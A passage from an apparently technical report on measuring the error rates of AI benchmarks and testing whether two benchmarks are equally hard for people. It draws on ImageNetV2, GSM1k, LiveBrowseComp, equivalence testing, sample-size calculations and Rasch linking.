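Audits outside web search have found much higher rates of faulty questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that its builders selected because leading models failed them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 668 of them (27%) without changes, revised 1,143 (46%) and couldn't settle the other 689 (28%). Some revisions fixed the notation or the worked solution rather than the answer. Still, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

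Other estimates for parts of the same exam differ. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on an analysis by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. The exam's makers later did their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%. The Decoder also reports that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. Given the formula, we would expect a high error rate when questions get so little checking after a screen that rewarded writers for defeating the models. But nobody has measured the error rate among the rejected drafts, so we don't know how much the screen contributed.

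Among text-based benchmarks, the clearest sign that a difficulty screen concentrates faulty questions comes from programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions, even though three experts had reviewed each task before the benchmark's release.

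That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 tasks are all sound. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated 5% to 10% for the whole set, partly because of the three-expert review. OpenAI didn't audit the easier tasks, so the exact ratio of the fault rate in the audited tasks to the rate in the whole benchmark is unknown. It is at most 3.6 (59.4 / 16.4), and would be lower if the easier tasks contain faults too.

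OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after finding that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review of the same tasks by engineers found 249. The results of even a careful audit therefore depend on how strict the reviewers are, and a difference of a few percentage points between two benchmarks' error rates may be due more to the reviewers than to the questions.

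Faulty questions distort results most when scores are high. Suppose that 5% of BrowseComp's questions are faulty, the rate Zhao and colleagues found in BrowseComp-Plus, and that a model can match a faulty reference answer only if it has seen that answer. GPT-6 Astra gets 8.5% of BrowseComp wrong, so faulty questions would make up about 59% of its errors. Someone who built a harder benchmark from the questions it missed would start with more faulty questions than sound ones.

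## How to compare the human difficulty of two benchmarks

When models score lower on a new benchmark than on an old one, the new questions may be harder. Builders can test this by checking whether people also find them harder. Two benchmarks have comparable human difficulty if the same people attempt both under the same rules and their solve rates and times differ by less than a margin set in advance.

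The definition includes speed because people can solve equal shares of two sets at very different speeds. Suppose people solve 30% of each set within two hours, but most of the solves come in the first 20 minutes on one set and in the last 20 on the other. With a 30-minute limit, people would solve far more questions from the first set. The survival curves should therefore stay close for the whole two hours, not just at the end.

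### Recipe, appearance and screening

Two benchmarks built with the same method can differ in difficulty because the method leaves many choices to the question writers. In inverted construction, for example, one writer can work backwards from a television series with thousands of fans, and another from an eight-minute film that hardly anyone has seen and that far fewer pages mention. Builders still often support a claim of equal difficulty with something that is easier to show, such as a shared method.

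Questions that look alike can differ in difficulty. Two questions might both ask for the fourth track on an album and give the same kinds of clues about the track's title and lyrics. If a fan site lists all of one artist's lyrics, the question about that artist takes a few minutes, while the other may take hours.

Passing the same screen doesn't show that two benchmarks are equally hard either, because the difficulty of the questions that pass depends on the drafts that were screened. In the earlier mixed pool, a new annotator would solve about 12% of the questions that survived three annotators. If 80% of the drafts had been hard instead of 50%, that figure would be 7%.

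LiveBrowseComp screened its questions with three people who had 30 minutes each, a much stricter test than BrowseComp's one person with ten minutes.

### The same people under the same rules

Published human scores for different benchmarks are hard to compare because they usually come from different people. People solved 22% of the EvoBrowseComp questions they tried and 29.2% of the BrowseComp questions, with a two-hour limit in both studies. EvoBrowseComp may be harder, or its six evaluators may have been weaker searchers than BrowseComp's experienced question writers. Scores from *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a set of 300 questions that involve images, are even less comparable because its participants had PhD-level expertise and only 30 minutes per question.

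Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran a small experiment in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that shows how much the choice of annotators can matter. They had built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Nine graduate students labeled 500 images from the original test set and 115 from the new one, in random order. These were roughly the 5% of each set that models most often got wrong.

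The students' accuracy on the original images ranged from 67% to 85%, but no student's scores on the two sets differed by more than five points. On average, they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. If the best student had labeled only original images and the weakest only new ones, the new set would have looked 14 points harder (85% against 71%). If they had swapped sets, it would have looked 16 points easier.

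The ratio of old to new questions should also be the same for every person. Suppose a strong searcher solves 50% of the questions in either set and a weak one solves 10%. The strong searcher tries eight old questions and two new ones, and the weak searcher tries two old and eight new. Together they solve, on average, 42% of the old questions and 18% of the new ones, even though the two sets are equally hard for each of them.

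A fair comparison tests both benchmarks under the same rules, including the same time limit, the same search tools and roughly the same dates. A 2025 solve rate for BrowseComp is a poor baseline for questions that people try in 2026, because AI summaries have become more common and some of BrowseComp's answers have leaked. Anyone building a new benchmark therefore has to test the old one again.

Mixing the order of the questions keeps practice and fatigue from favoring one set. If annotators tried all the BrowseComp questions first, they would start the new ones with many hours of practice and perhaps less patience.

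The people answering the questions also shouldn't know which benchmark each question comes from. Someone who believes the new benchmark is especially hard may give up sooner, and someone who works for its builder may try harder. This matters more under a minimum-effort rule than under a strict limit, because people decide how long to continue after the minimum.

### ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, by closely following the original procedure. They took candidate images from the photo site Flickr, the source of many ImageNet pictures, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Like ImageNet's builders, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 new images, and models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

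With so many images, chance could explain only about one point of this drop. The scores also showed little sign of overfitting, even though researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the original images. Overfitting should have made later models gain less on the new images than on the old ones, but each extra point on the original set came with about 1.1 points on the new set, and the models' ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder for models.

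They had tried to prevent this by matching the two sets on human ratings. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers saw each image, and the image's selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. For each class, the researchers estimated the distribution of selection frequencies among the original images and drew ten new images to fit it.

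They also drew two other sets from the same candidates. One used only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other used the ten most-selected images in each class. The researchers checked all three sets by hand and removed images with wrong labels.

| How the researchers chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in model accuracy from the original |
|---|---|---|
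| Matched to the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Ten most-selected images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

One choice near the end of the recipe therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points. The matched set had the largest drop, even though it should have been the fairest comparison, since the original images had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment.

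Test sets that look alike can also produce different model scores. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained neural networks to tell the original images from new ones, and the best network was right only 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Models still scored between 3 and 15 points lower on the new images.

### When the selection scores are also the evidence

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that ImageNetV2 matched the original ImageNet much less closely than it seemed to. This was because the ImageNetV2 team chose images using ratings that contained random error, then used the same ratings as evidence that the two sets matched.

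Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins match the rigged ones on the recorded flips, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten.

The same thing can happen with search questions. Suppose people have a 40% chance of solving any question in an old benchmark. A builder has 1,000 new drafts that are harder, with only a 20% chance each, but doesn't know this. Five people try each draft, and the builder keeps those that exactly two of them solve, since two out of five is 40%. About 205 drafts pass:

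1,000 × 10 × 0.2² × 0.8³ ≈ 205

The drafts that passed have a recorded solve rate of exactly 40%, but new people will solve only 20% of them. These drafts passed because slightly more people than usual happened to solve them.

In a more realistic case, half the drafts have a 40% chance of being solved and half have a 20% chance. The builder then keeps about 173 suitable drafts and 102 that are too hard, and new people solve 33% of the set. Testing each draft on 20 people and keeping those that exactly eight solve raises this to 38%, so using more annotators reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

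The direction of the bias depends on the drafts. If most of them were too easy, the matched set would come out too easy as well. Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a simple case in which selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a common family of curves for proportions. The candidates follow Beta(α, β), the original images follow Beta(α + 1, β), and n workers rate each image. The matched set then consists of two parts:

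- a share n / (n + α + β) with the same distribution as the original images
- a share (α + β) / (n + α + β) with the same distribution as the unselected candidates

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the set is as intended, and the other 29% is no better than it would be without selection. With 40 workers, that 29% falls to 9%.

To measure the bias in practice, Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings from 40 workers per image. They put original images, ImageNetV2 images and other candidates in the same grids, shuffled the order for each worker, and didn't reveal the sources. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2 had been two points ahead in the first experiment.

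The ratings of the original images also rose from 71% to 85%, although the images hadn't changed. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to differences in how they ran the task, such as hiring only workers with good records and including more suitable images in each grid. Comparing the new 80.7% for ImageNetV2 with the old 71% for ImageNet would have made the ImageNetV2 images look easier, so both sets need to be rated under the same rules.

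Accuracy across the tested models originally dropped by 11.7 points. Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the original set on the new ratings reduced the drop to 5.7 points. Even 40 ratings contain some random error, so the researchers corrected for that. A standard statistical correction lowered the estimated drop to 4.6 points, and a more detailed model of the error lowered it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By this last estimate, the poor match accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

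The first experiment's own data also showed signs of the bias. Repeating the matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points. With some ratings set aside, the ratings used for selection overstated the images' true selection frequency by two to three points.

A test with new annotators avoids this bias because their luck did not affect which questions were chosen. The question set has to be final before the test. If a builder sees that the new annotators solve too few questions and drops some of the unsolved ones to close the gap, those attempts have influenced the selection, and the builder needs another group of annotators. The old benchmark also needs new attempts, since its builders chose questions by who failed to solve them too.

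### Five people and 2,000 images

Selection frequency measures whether workers accept a label, and accepting a label is easier than naming the object in a picture. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) gave people the same task as the models, choosing one of 1,000 classes for each image. They shuffled 1,000 images from the original ImageNet with 1,000 from ImageNetV2, and five people labeled all of them over 28 days. The labelers could consult 100 example images per class and a guide they had written during training.

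About a fifth of the images had more than one correct label, for example because a photograph of a desk also showed a keyboard. The researchers therefore accepted any label that reviewers had judged correct.

| Labeler or model | Original images | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
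| ResNet50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% |

Each person's two scores were within a percentage point of each other, while models lost 5 to 8 points. The AdvProp model scored between persons A and B on the original images and still lost more than five points, so people's scores probably didn't stay steady just because they were already close to 100%.

All five labelers co-wrote the paper, so they knew what the experiment was testing. Three had also reviewed labels for the same images, but then did not look at them for six months. The other two, persons D and E, had never seen the test images, and their results show the same pattern. All five had trained only on original ImageNet images, which should have favored the original set if it had any effect.

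These results are compatible with the lower ratings that Engstrom and colleagues found for ImageNetV2, because the two studies had different people doing different tasks. A crowdworker glancing at a grid may skip an unclear picture that a trained person can identify with a guide and a minute's thought. ImageNetV2 can therefore be slightly harder for crowdworkers but about equally hard for trained labelers.

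A formula from Recht and colleagues helps explain why a match for one group may fail for another. They assume that item difficulties in each set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Someone with skill s then gets this share right:

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a share between 0 and 1. Suppose a group of searchers solves 30% of the questions in each of two sets, one where all questions are equally hard (σ = 0) and one where difficulty varies widely (σ = √3). If the group's skill rises by 1.5 units, it will solve 84% of the uniform set but only 59% of the varied one. Anyone who claims that two benchmarks are comparably difficult should therefore report who attempted the questions. Having several people try each question also helps, because it shows how widely the questions vary in difficulty.

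*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that two newer models beat person E on the original images across all classes, though people remained slightly better on objects. The models' results don't affect the comparison of the two sets, which compares each person's score on one set with their score on the other.

Faulty questions can still distort such a comparison. If one benchmark has more of them, people will solve fewer of its questions even when the sound questions in both are equally hard.

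Faulty questions probably have little effect on the comparison between EvoBrowseComp and BrowseComp. When Wang and colleagues checked 400 EvoBrowseComp questions, 90.8% were unambiguous and consistent with their evidence. If nobody can solve the other 9.2%, excluding them raises people's solve rate from 22% to about 24%. If 5% of BrowseComp's questions are also faulty and unsolvable, excluding those raises its solve rate from 29.2% to about 31%. The gap between the benchmarks shrinks by less than one percentage point.

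### GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had memorized GSM8k, a public set of grade-school math problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and made more effort than most benchmark builders to match the difficulty of the original.

The researchers first matched the new problems to GSM8k by number of steps. Writers received three GSM8k problems with the same number of steps and wrote new ones that also took that many. The researchers estimated the number of steps in a GSM8k problem by counting the calculator operations in its published solution, which they acknowledge is only a rough guide to difficulty.

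The researchers then matched the size of the answers, because models do worse with large numbers. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8k's, so they dropped 170 of the 1,375 problems that had passed the quality checks to bring the distributions closer. They could calculate answer sizes exactly, so this step didn't have the random error that spoiled the ImageNetV2 match.

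Nineteen people who hadn't written any of the problems then took an odd-one-out test. They saw groups of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for picking the GSM1k problem. They were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognize the GSM1k problem, they recognized it only about 2% of the time.

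This test only compares how the problems look, so it can't show that they are equally hard. But people who can't tell two sets apart can't treat them differently, so a builder could run the same test before a human comparison to find out whether participants are likely to guess where the questions come from.

To compare the difficulty of GSM8k and GSM1k directly, researchers gave 14 people who hadn't written any problems 15 minutes to solve as many GSM8k problems as they could, with a reward based on the number solved. The researchers then repeated the exercise with GSM1k. On average, people solved 4.07 GSM8k problems (one every 3.7 minutes) and 4.36 GSM1k problems (one every 3.4 minutes). GSM1k therefore seems about as hard as GSM8k, or slightly easier.

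A 15-minute test works well for problems that most people can solve, because people differ mainly in speed. It wouldn't work for BrowseComp, where most people would solve nothing in that time. Test order is also a weakness of the GSM1k comparison, because if the same 14 people did GSM8k first, practice could explain some or all of their 7% improvement on GSM1k.

Finally, the researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k and so couldn't have contained it. Each model scored about the same on GSM1k as on GSM8k. This is a clever control, because these models should do worse on GSM1k only if its problems are harder. But both are weak at math, and a model that fails nearly every problem would score about the same on two sets even if their difficulty were quite different.

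Zhang and colleagues caution that GSM8k and GSM1k are very similar but not identical. Even so, harder problems probably don't explain why some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, because people did at least as well on it as on GSM8k.

Search benchmarks can't easily use this kind of control. An older model can run with today's search tools, but it will know more about the subjects of old questions than about events from the past 90 days. If it does worse on the recent questions, that could be because it knows less about their subjects or because their answers are harder to find.

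### LiveBrowseComp's human comparison

*LiveBrowseComp* was designed to match BrowseComp's difficulty, so its question writers trained on BrowseComp questions. In its human study, each annotator in the separate group tried questions from both benchmarks, using only web search and with the same two-hour minimum.

The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions. LiveBrowseComp's builders also compared how long people spent on each set, separately for solved and unsolved questions, and found closely matching distributions. They concluded that answers are similarly difficult to find in the two benchmarks, and that harder questions don't explain why models score much lower on LiveBrowseComp.

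The design gets the most important things right. The same people tried both sets under the same effort rule, and the comparison used their results from actual searching rather than how hard the questions looked or were rated. The builders also retested BrowseComp instead of relying on its published solve rate. Because the annotators had not taken part in the difficulty screen, luck in that screen doesn't bias the 31%.

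The main weakness is that *LiveBrowseComp* reports little about the study. It doesn't give the number of people or attempts, so we can't tell how much of the close match is luck. It also gives no margin set in advance, and doesn't report how the builders chose the questions, whether each person tried the two sets in equal proportions, or whether the order was mixed.

Hiding the source of the questions would have been difficult. One of the LiveBrowseComp sample questions begins by mentioning a software flaw disclosed in 2026, and BrowseComp came out in April 2025, so anyone who knew that release date could tell which benchmark the question came from. The builders could at least have avoided telling people that the study compared two benchmarks, and added some recent questions from other sources so that a 2026 date didn't identify a question as LiveBrowseComp's.

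Earlier practice may also have made BrowseComp questions easier for the people in the human study. It is unclear whether they went through the writers' training, but if they did, each had already spent many hours on BrowseComp questions and none on LiveBrowseComp questions. Equal solve rates would then suggest that LiveBrowseComp is slightly easier than BrowseComp for people without that practice.

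If the two benchmarks started with similar draft questions, LiveBrowseComp should have fewer solves in the first 30 minutes because its screen was stricter. An equal number of early solves would suggest that its draft questions were easier to begin with, or that its screeners were weaker searchers than the people in the human study.

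## How much evidence shows that two benchmarks are equally hard

The one-point gap between people's solve rates on BrowseComp (30%) and LiveBrowseComp (31%) is weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard if the study was small, because a small study can easily produce such a gap even when the sets differ a lot in difficulty. *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't report the number of attempts, so its study could be almost any size. Three solves in ten attempts on BrowseComp and four in 13 on LiveBrowseComp would round to the same percentages, though the actual study was presumably much larger.

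### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Researchers often compare two rates with a significance test. They calculate how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw if the true rates were equal. If that would happen more than 5% of the time, they call the difference not significant. The true rates may be equal, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

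Suppose people's true solve rates on two benchmarks are 30% and 40%. A standard significance test misses this ten-point difference about two times in three with 100 attempts on each benchmark, and about nine times in ten with 20. A builder can therefore make a finding of no significant difference more likely by running a smaller study.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives an example of this mistake from medicine. A trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

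The mistake is still common. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed AI model performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal, and five reported too little for a reader to check the claim.

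### Setting a margin and checking the interval

Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the two benchmarks differ by at least some margin. The builder can claim that they are equivalent only if the data rule this out. The margin is the smallest difference that would matter. If it is ten points, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie between −10 and +10.

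The usual method, called two one-sided tests, uses one test to rule out that the new benchmark is harder by the margin or more, and another to rule out that it is easier by that much. Each test has a 5% error rate, so together they correspond to a 90% confidence interval rather than the more familiar 95%.

For solve rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent attempts, the standard error of the difference is

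SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, and the 95% interval extends 1.96. With 100 attempts per benchmark and solve rates of 30% and 31%, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 percentage points. The table shows the intervals for several possible study sizes. Positive numbers mean that people solve a larger share of LiveBrowseComp.

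| Attempts per benchmark | 95% interval (points) | 90% interval (points) | Smaller than a 10-point margin? | Smaller than a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −17.0 to +19.0 | −14.1 to +16.1 | No | No |
| 100 | −11.8 to +13.8 | −9.7 to +11.7 | No | No |
| 200 | −8.0 to +10.0 | −6.6 to +8.6 | Yes | No |
| 400 | −5.4 to +7.4 | −4.4 to +6.4 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | −3.0 to +5.0 | −2.4 to +4.4 | Yes | Yes |

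With 100 attempts per benchmark, even identical solve rates of 30% would not show that the two benchmarks' true solve rates are within ten points of each other, because the 90% interval for the difference would run from −10.7 to +10.7 points.

LiveBrowseComp would need less data to defend the weaker claim that its questions are not much harder for people than BrowseComp's. It aims to show that harder questions don't explain the models' lower scores, so it wouldn't matter if its questions were easier for people. The weaker claim therefore depends only on the lower end of the interval. At 100 attempts that is −9.7 points, just enough to rule out a LiveBrowseComp solve rate ten or more points below BrowseComp's. Calling the two benchmarks comparable requires both ends of the interval.

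### Choosing the margin

Recent AI studies have used margins of three to ten points. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, tested AI models on puzzles in English and Korean with a margin of ten points, and the differences ranged from −2.7 to +5.0. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five points and repeats the test with three and seven to show whether the conclusion depends on the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of three points on a 100-point scale partly on the grounds that this is only about a fifth of a standard deviation of the scores.

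Ten points is a wide margin when people solve only 30% of the questions. Researchers with a large enough sample could declare two benchmarks equivalent even if people solved 22% of one and 29% of the other, about the rates for EvoBrowseComp and BrowseComp. But a human difference of under ten points is small compared with the drop in model scores, which are roughly 25 to 40 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. A ten-point margin therefore seems acceptable for studying that drop, while a builder who wants to use two sets interchangeably should aim for five points or less.

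When there is no other basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the study has enough data to rule out. With 100 attempts per benchmark, that would be about 19 percentage points. This margin makes the study's limits clear, but it isn't much use here because 30% and 12% would count as equal.

The builder has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a builder who has already seen an interval from −9.7 to +11.7 can pick a margin of 12 points and pass.

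### How many attempts a study needs

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a set of online tools for planning clinical trials, give this formula for the number of attempts per benchmark:

n = 2 × (z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² × π(1 − π) / d²

π is the true solve rate, which the formula assumes is the same for both benchmarks, and d is the margin. α is the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence, usually 5%. β is the chance of failing to show equivalence when the benchmarks are equally hard, which is 20% in a study with 80% power. The z terms are the corresponding values from the standard normal distribution, 1.645 and 1.282, so the square of their sum is about 8.56.

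With a solve rate of 30% and a ten-point margin, the formula gives

n = 2 × 8.56 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 360

Halving the margin to five points quadruples this to 1,439. These numbers are higher than the table of intervals might suggest because the table assumes an observed gap of one point. A builder planning a study can't count on a gap that small, since chance may produce a gap of four or five points even if the benchmarks are equally hard.

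Some versions of the formula, including those in Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* and in Singh's paper, use β instead of β/2 and give only 260 and 1,039 attempts. If the true difference is zero, a study can fail at either end of the interval, so studies of these sizes would have about 60% power, not 80%.

Penn State also warns that assuming a true difference of zero is optimistic. If the true solve rates are 30% and 32%, the study needs about 430 attempts per benchmark for a ten-point margin and about 2,940 for a five-point margin. The two-point difference has a larger effect on the five-point margin because it is two fifths of that margin.

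### Hours and money

A failed attempt that ends at two hours costs $19.20 at LiveBrowseComp's rate of about $9.60 an hour. If 70% of attempts fail this way and the rest succeed in an hour on average, the average attempt takes 1.7 hours and costs about $16.

| Study | Attempts on both benchmarks | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts per benchmark | 200 | 340 | $3,300 |
| Ten-point margin, 80% power | 720 | 1,224 | $11,800 |
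| Five-point margin, 80% power | 2,878 | 4,893 | $47,000 |

Failed attempts account for 82% of the time. The real cost would be higher if two hours were the minimum search time and some people searched for longer. The figures also leave out any fee an annotation company charges on top of wages. For comparison, the failed attempts needed to screen LiveBrowseComp's 335 final questions cost about $4,800. A study with a ten-point margin would cost more than twice that amount, and one with a five-point margin would cost nearly ten times that amount.

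### Repeated attempts by one person or on one question

The formula counts every attempt as separate evidence. In practice, a few people make many attempts each, and a strong searcher's results tend to resemble one another. Statisticians call such groups clusters. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that ignoring clusters makes confidence intervals too narrow. In the extreme case, if all the results in a cluster are the same, measuring more than one of them adds no information.

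The design effect measures the loss. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives it as

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the average number of attempts per person and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between two attempts by the same person. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

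Suppose 18 people each try 20 questions, making 360 attempts on a benchmark. The people's true solve rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The ICC is then 0.15² / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.107, and the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.107, or about 3. The 360 attempts therefore provide as much information as about 118 independent ones. If a different group of 18 people tried the other benchmark, the 90% interval would extend about 9.8 points on either side of the observed difference, compared with 5.6 if all the attempts were independent. Almost any observed gap would then fail a ten-point test.

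Repeating questions causes the same problem. If all 18 people try the same 20 questions from each benchmark, the result depends heavily on which 20 the builder picked. If the questions' true solve rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of questions alone gives the difference between the benchmarks' average solve rates a standard error of 7.9 points. Adding more people doesn't reduce that error.

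The remedy is to spread the attempts over as many questions as possible. LiveBrowseComp has only 335 questions, so a ten-point margin requires second attempts on some of them, and a five-point margin requires more than four attempts per question. Repeated attempts do less harm if people try every question equally often, because luck in choosing questions then can't affect the result for that benchmark. That luck still affects any claim about future questions written the same way.

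### What pairing by person adds

If the same people try both benchmarks, a strong searcher raises both solve rates and a weak one lowers both, so differences in ability largely cancel. The builder calculates each person's solve rate on the new set minus their rate on the old one, then averages these differences. Their standard deviation follows from the formula that Lakens uses for paired data:

SD of the differences = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

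SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of people's solve rates on the two sets, and r is the correlation between the two rates across people.

In the example with 18 people, the observed rates on each set have a standard deviation of about 17.9 points. This is more than the 15-point standard deviation in ability because 20 attempts measure each person's ability imperfectly. The correlation between people's rates on the two sets is about 0.71, so the differences between each person's two rates have a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Having the same people attempt both sets therefore narrows the 90% interval from 9.8 points on either side to about 5.3. With separate groups, the builder would need about 61 people per benchmark for the same precision.

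The benefit is smaller if some people are much better at one set than at the other, because r is then lower. A film enthusiast might do well on one benchmark and poorly on another that has more questions about software.

Singh pairs results differently, by running two versions of a model on the same questions. This reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of about four across the study's comparisons. Two separate benchmarks have no questions in common, so a builder can pair results only by having the same people work on both.

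GSM1k's human test, which had only 14 participants, gives reasonable evidence that GSM1k isn't much harder than GSM8k, but weak evidence that the two are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues report that participants solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a 90% interval from 0.37 fewer GSM1k problems to 0.95 more, so GSM1k could be anywhere from about 9% slower to 23% faster to solve. If the same people did both tests and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the range would narrow to between 5% slower and 19% faster.

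### Putting both benchmarks on one scale

A difference in percentage points depends on who takes the test. If nobody can solve anything in either benchmark, their solve rates match perfectly whatever their difficulty. Psychologists who compare exams often avoid this problem with the Rasch model, which gives each person an ability B and each question a difficulty D. If P is the chance that this person solves this question, then

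ln(P / (1 − P)) = B − D

The left side is the log-odds of a solve, which is zero when the chance is 50%, about −0.85 at 30% and about −2.2 at 10%. Making a question harder lowers the log-odds by the same amount for everyone, but the drop in percentage points depends on the starting chance. The next table assumes that all questions within a set are equally hard, and shows the effect of making those in a new set 0.5 units harder than those in the old set.

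| Solve rate on the old set | Solve rate on the new set | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| 30% | 21% | 9 points |
| 10% | 6% | 4 points |

On these benchmarks, weak searchers would pass a ten-point test and strong ones would fail it. Setting the margin in log-odds avoids this, as long as the model fits the data.

An analyst can use the model to compare two benchmarks with no common questions if some people have tried both. This is called common-person linking. Suppose the analyst fits the model to the old benchmark alone, setting its average difficulty to zero, and finds that the shared solvers have an average ability of −0.9. Fitting the new benchmark separately in the same way gives those solvers an average of −1.2. They are the same people, so the new questions must be 0.3 units harder on average. The analyst can also fit all the results at once, which puts every question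 and person on one scale.

Atalay Kabasakal and Gündüz (2026), in *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing*, used both methods to compare paper and computer versions of a Turkish foreign-language exam. In each pair, the versions had 80 questions apiece and none in common, and between 745 and 2,464 people took both. The average difference was at most about 0.17 units, or roughly four percentage points for someone who gets half the questions right. The two methods gave almost identical question difficulties.

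Having the same people solve both sets of questions controls for ability only if their ability stays the same. The Turkish exams took place 15 to 76 days apart, so some people may have studied in between. A search study can avoid most of this problem by mixing questions from both benchmarks in the same sessions.

In the earlier example, two equally hard sets looked 24 points apart because people tried them in unequal proportions. The Rasch model also corrects for this, by comparing each person's results on one set with the same person's results on the other. Given enough attempts, it would estimate a gap of about zero.

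*Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* describes the Rasch model as suitable for studies with few questions and small or medium samples, where more complex models need too much data. But *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)* explains that the model assumes all questions measure one underlying ability, for every group of people, and separate strong from weak solvers equally well. Search questions may violate the first assumption, because knowing about vulnerability databases doesn't help much with finding an obscure film. A benchmark builder can check this by estimating the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks separately for people with different backgrounds. If the estimates differ, a single number for everyone is misleading.

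Equal average difficulty doesn't guarantee equal solve rates either. A searcher with an ability of −0.85 solves 30% of the questions in a benchmark where every question has a difficulty of zero. The same searcher solves 41% of the questions, mostly easy ones, in a benchmark where half are at −2 and half at +2, although its average difficulty is also zero. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted this kind of model to AI systems' results on 25 benchmarks and found that the questions in ten of them were far from evenly spread across the range of difficulty.

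Measuring this spread takes many attempts per question. For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues had 12 AI models each attempt every question up to 32 times. Even if 12 people tried each question only once, covering all of LiveBrowseComp and 335 BrowseComp questions would take 8,040 attempts and cost about $131,000. Estimating only the average gap would cost much less.

### Comparing solve times

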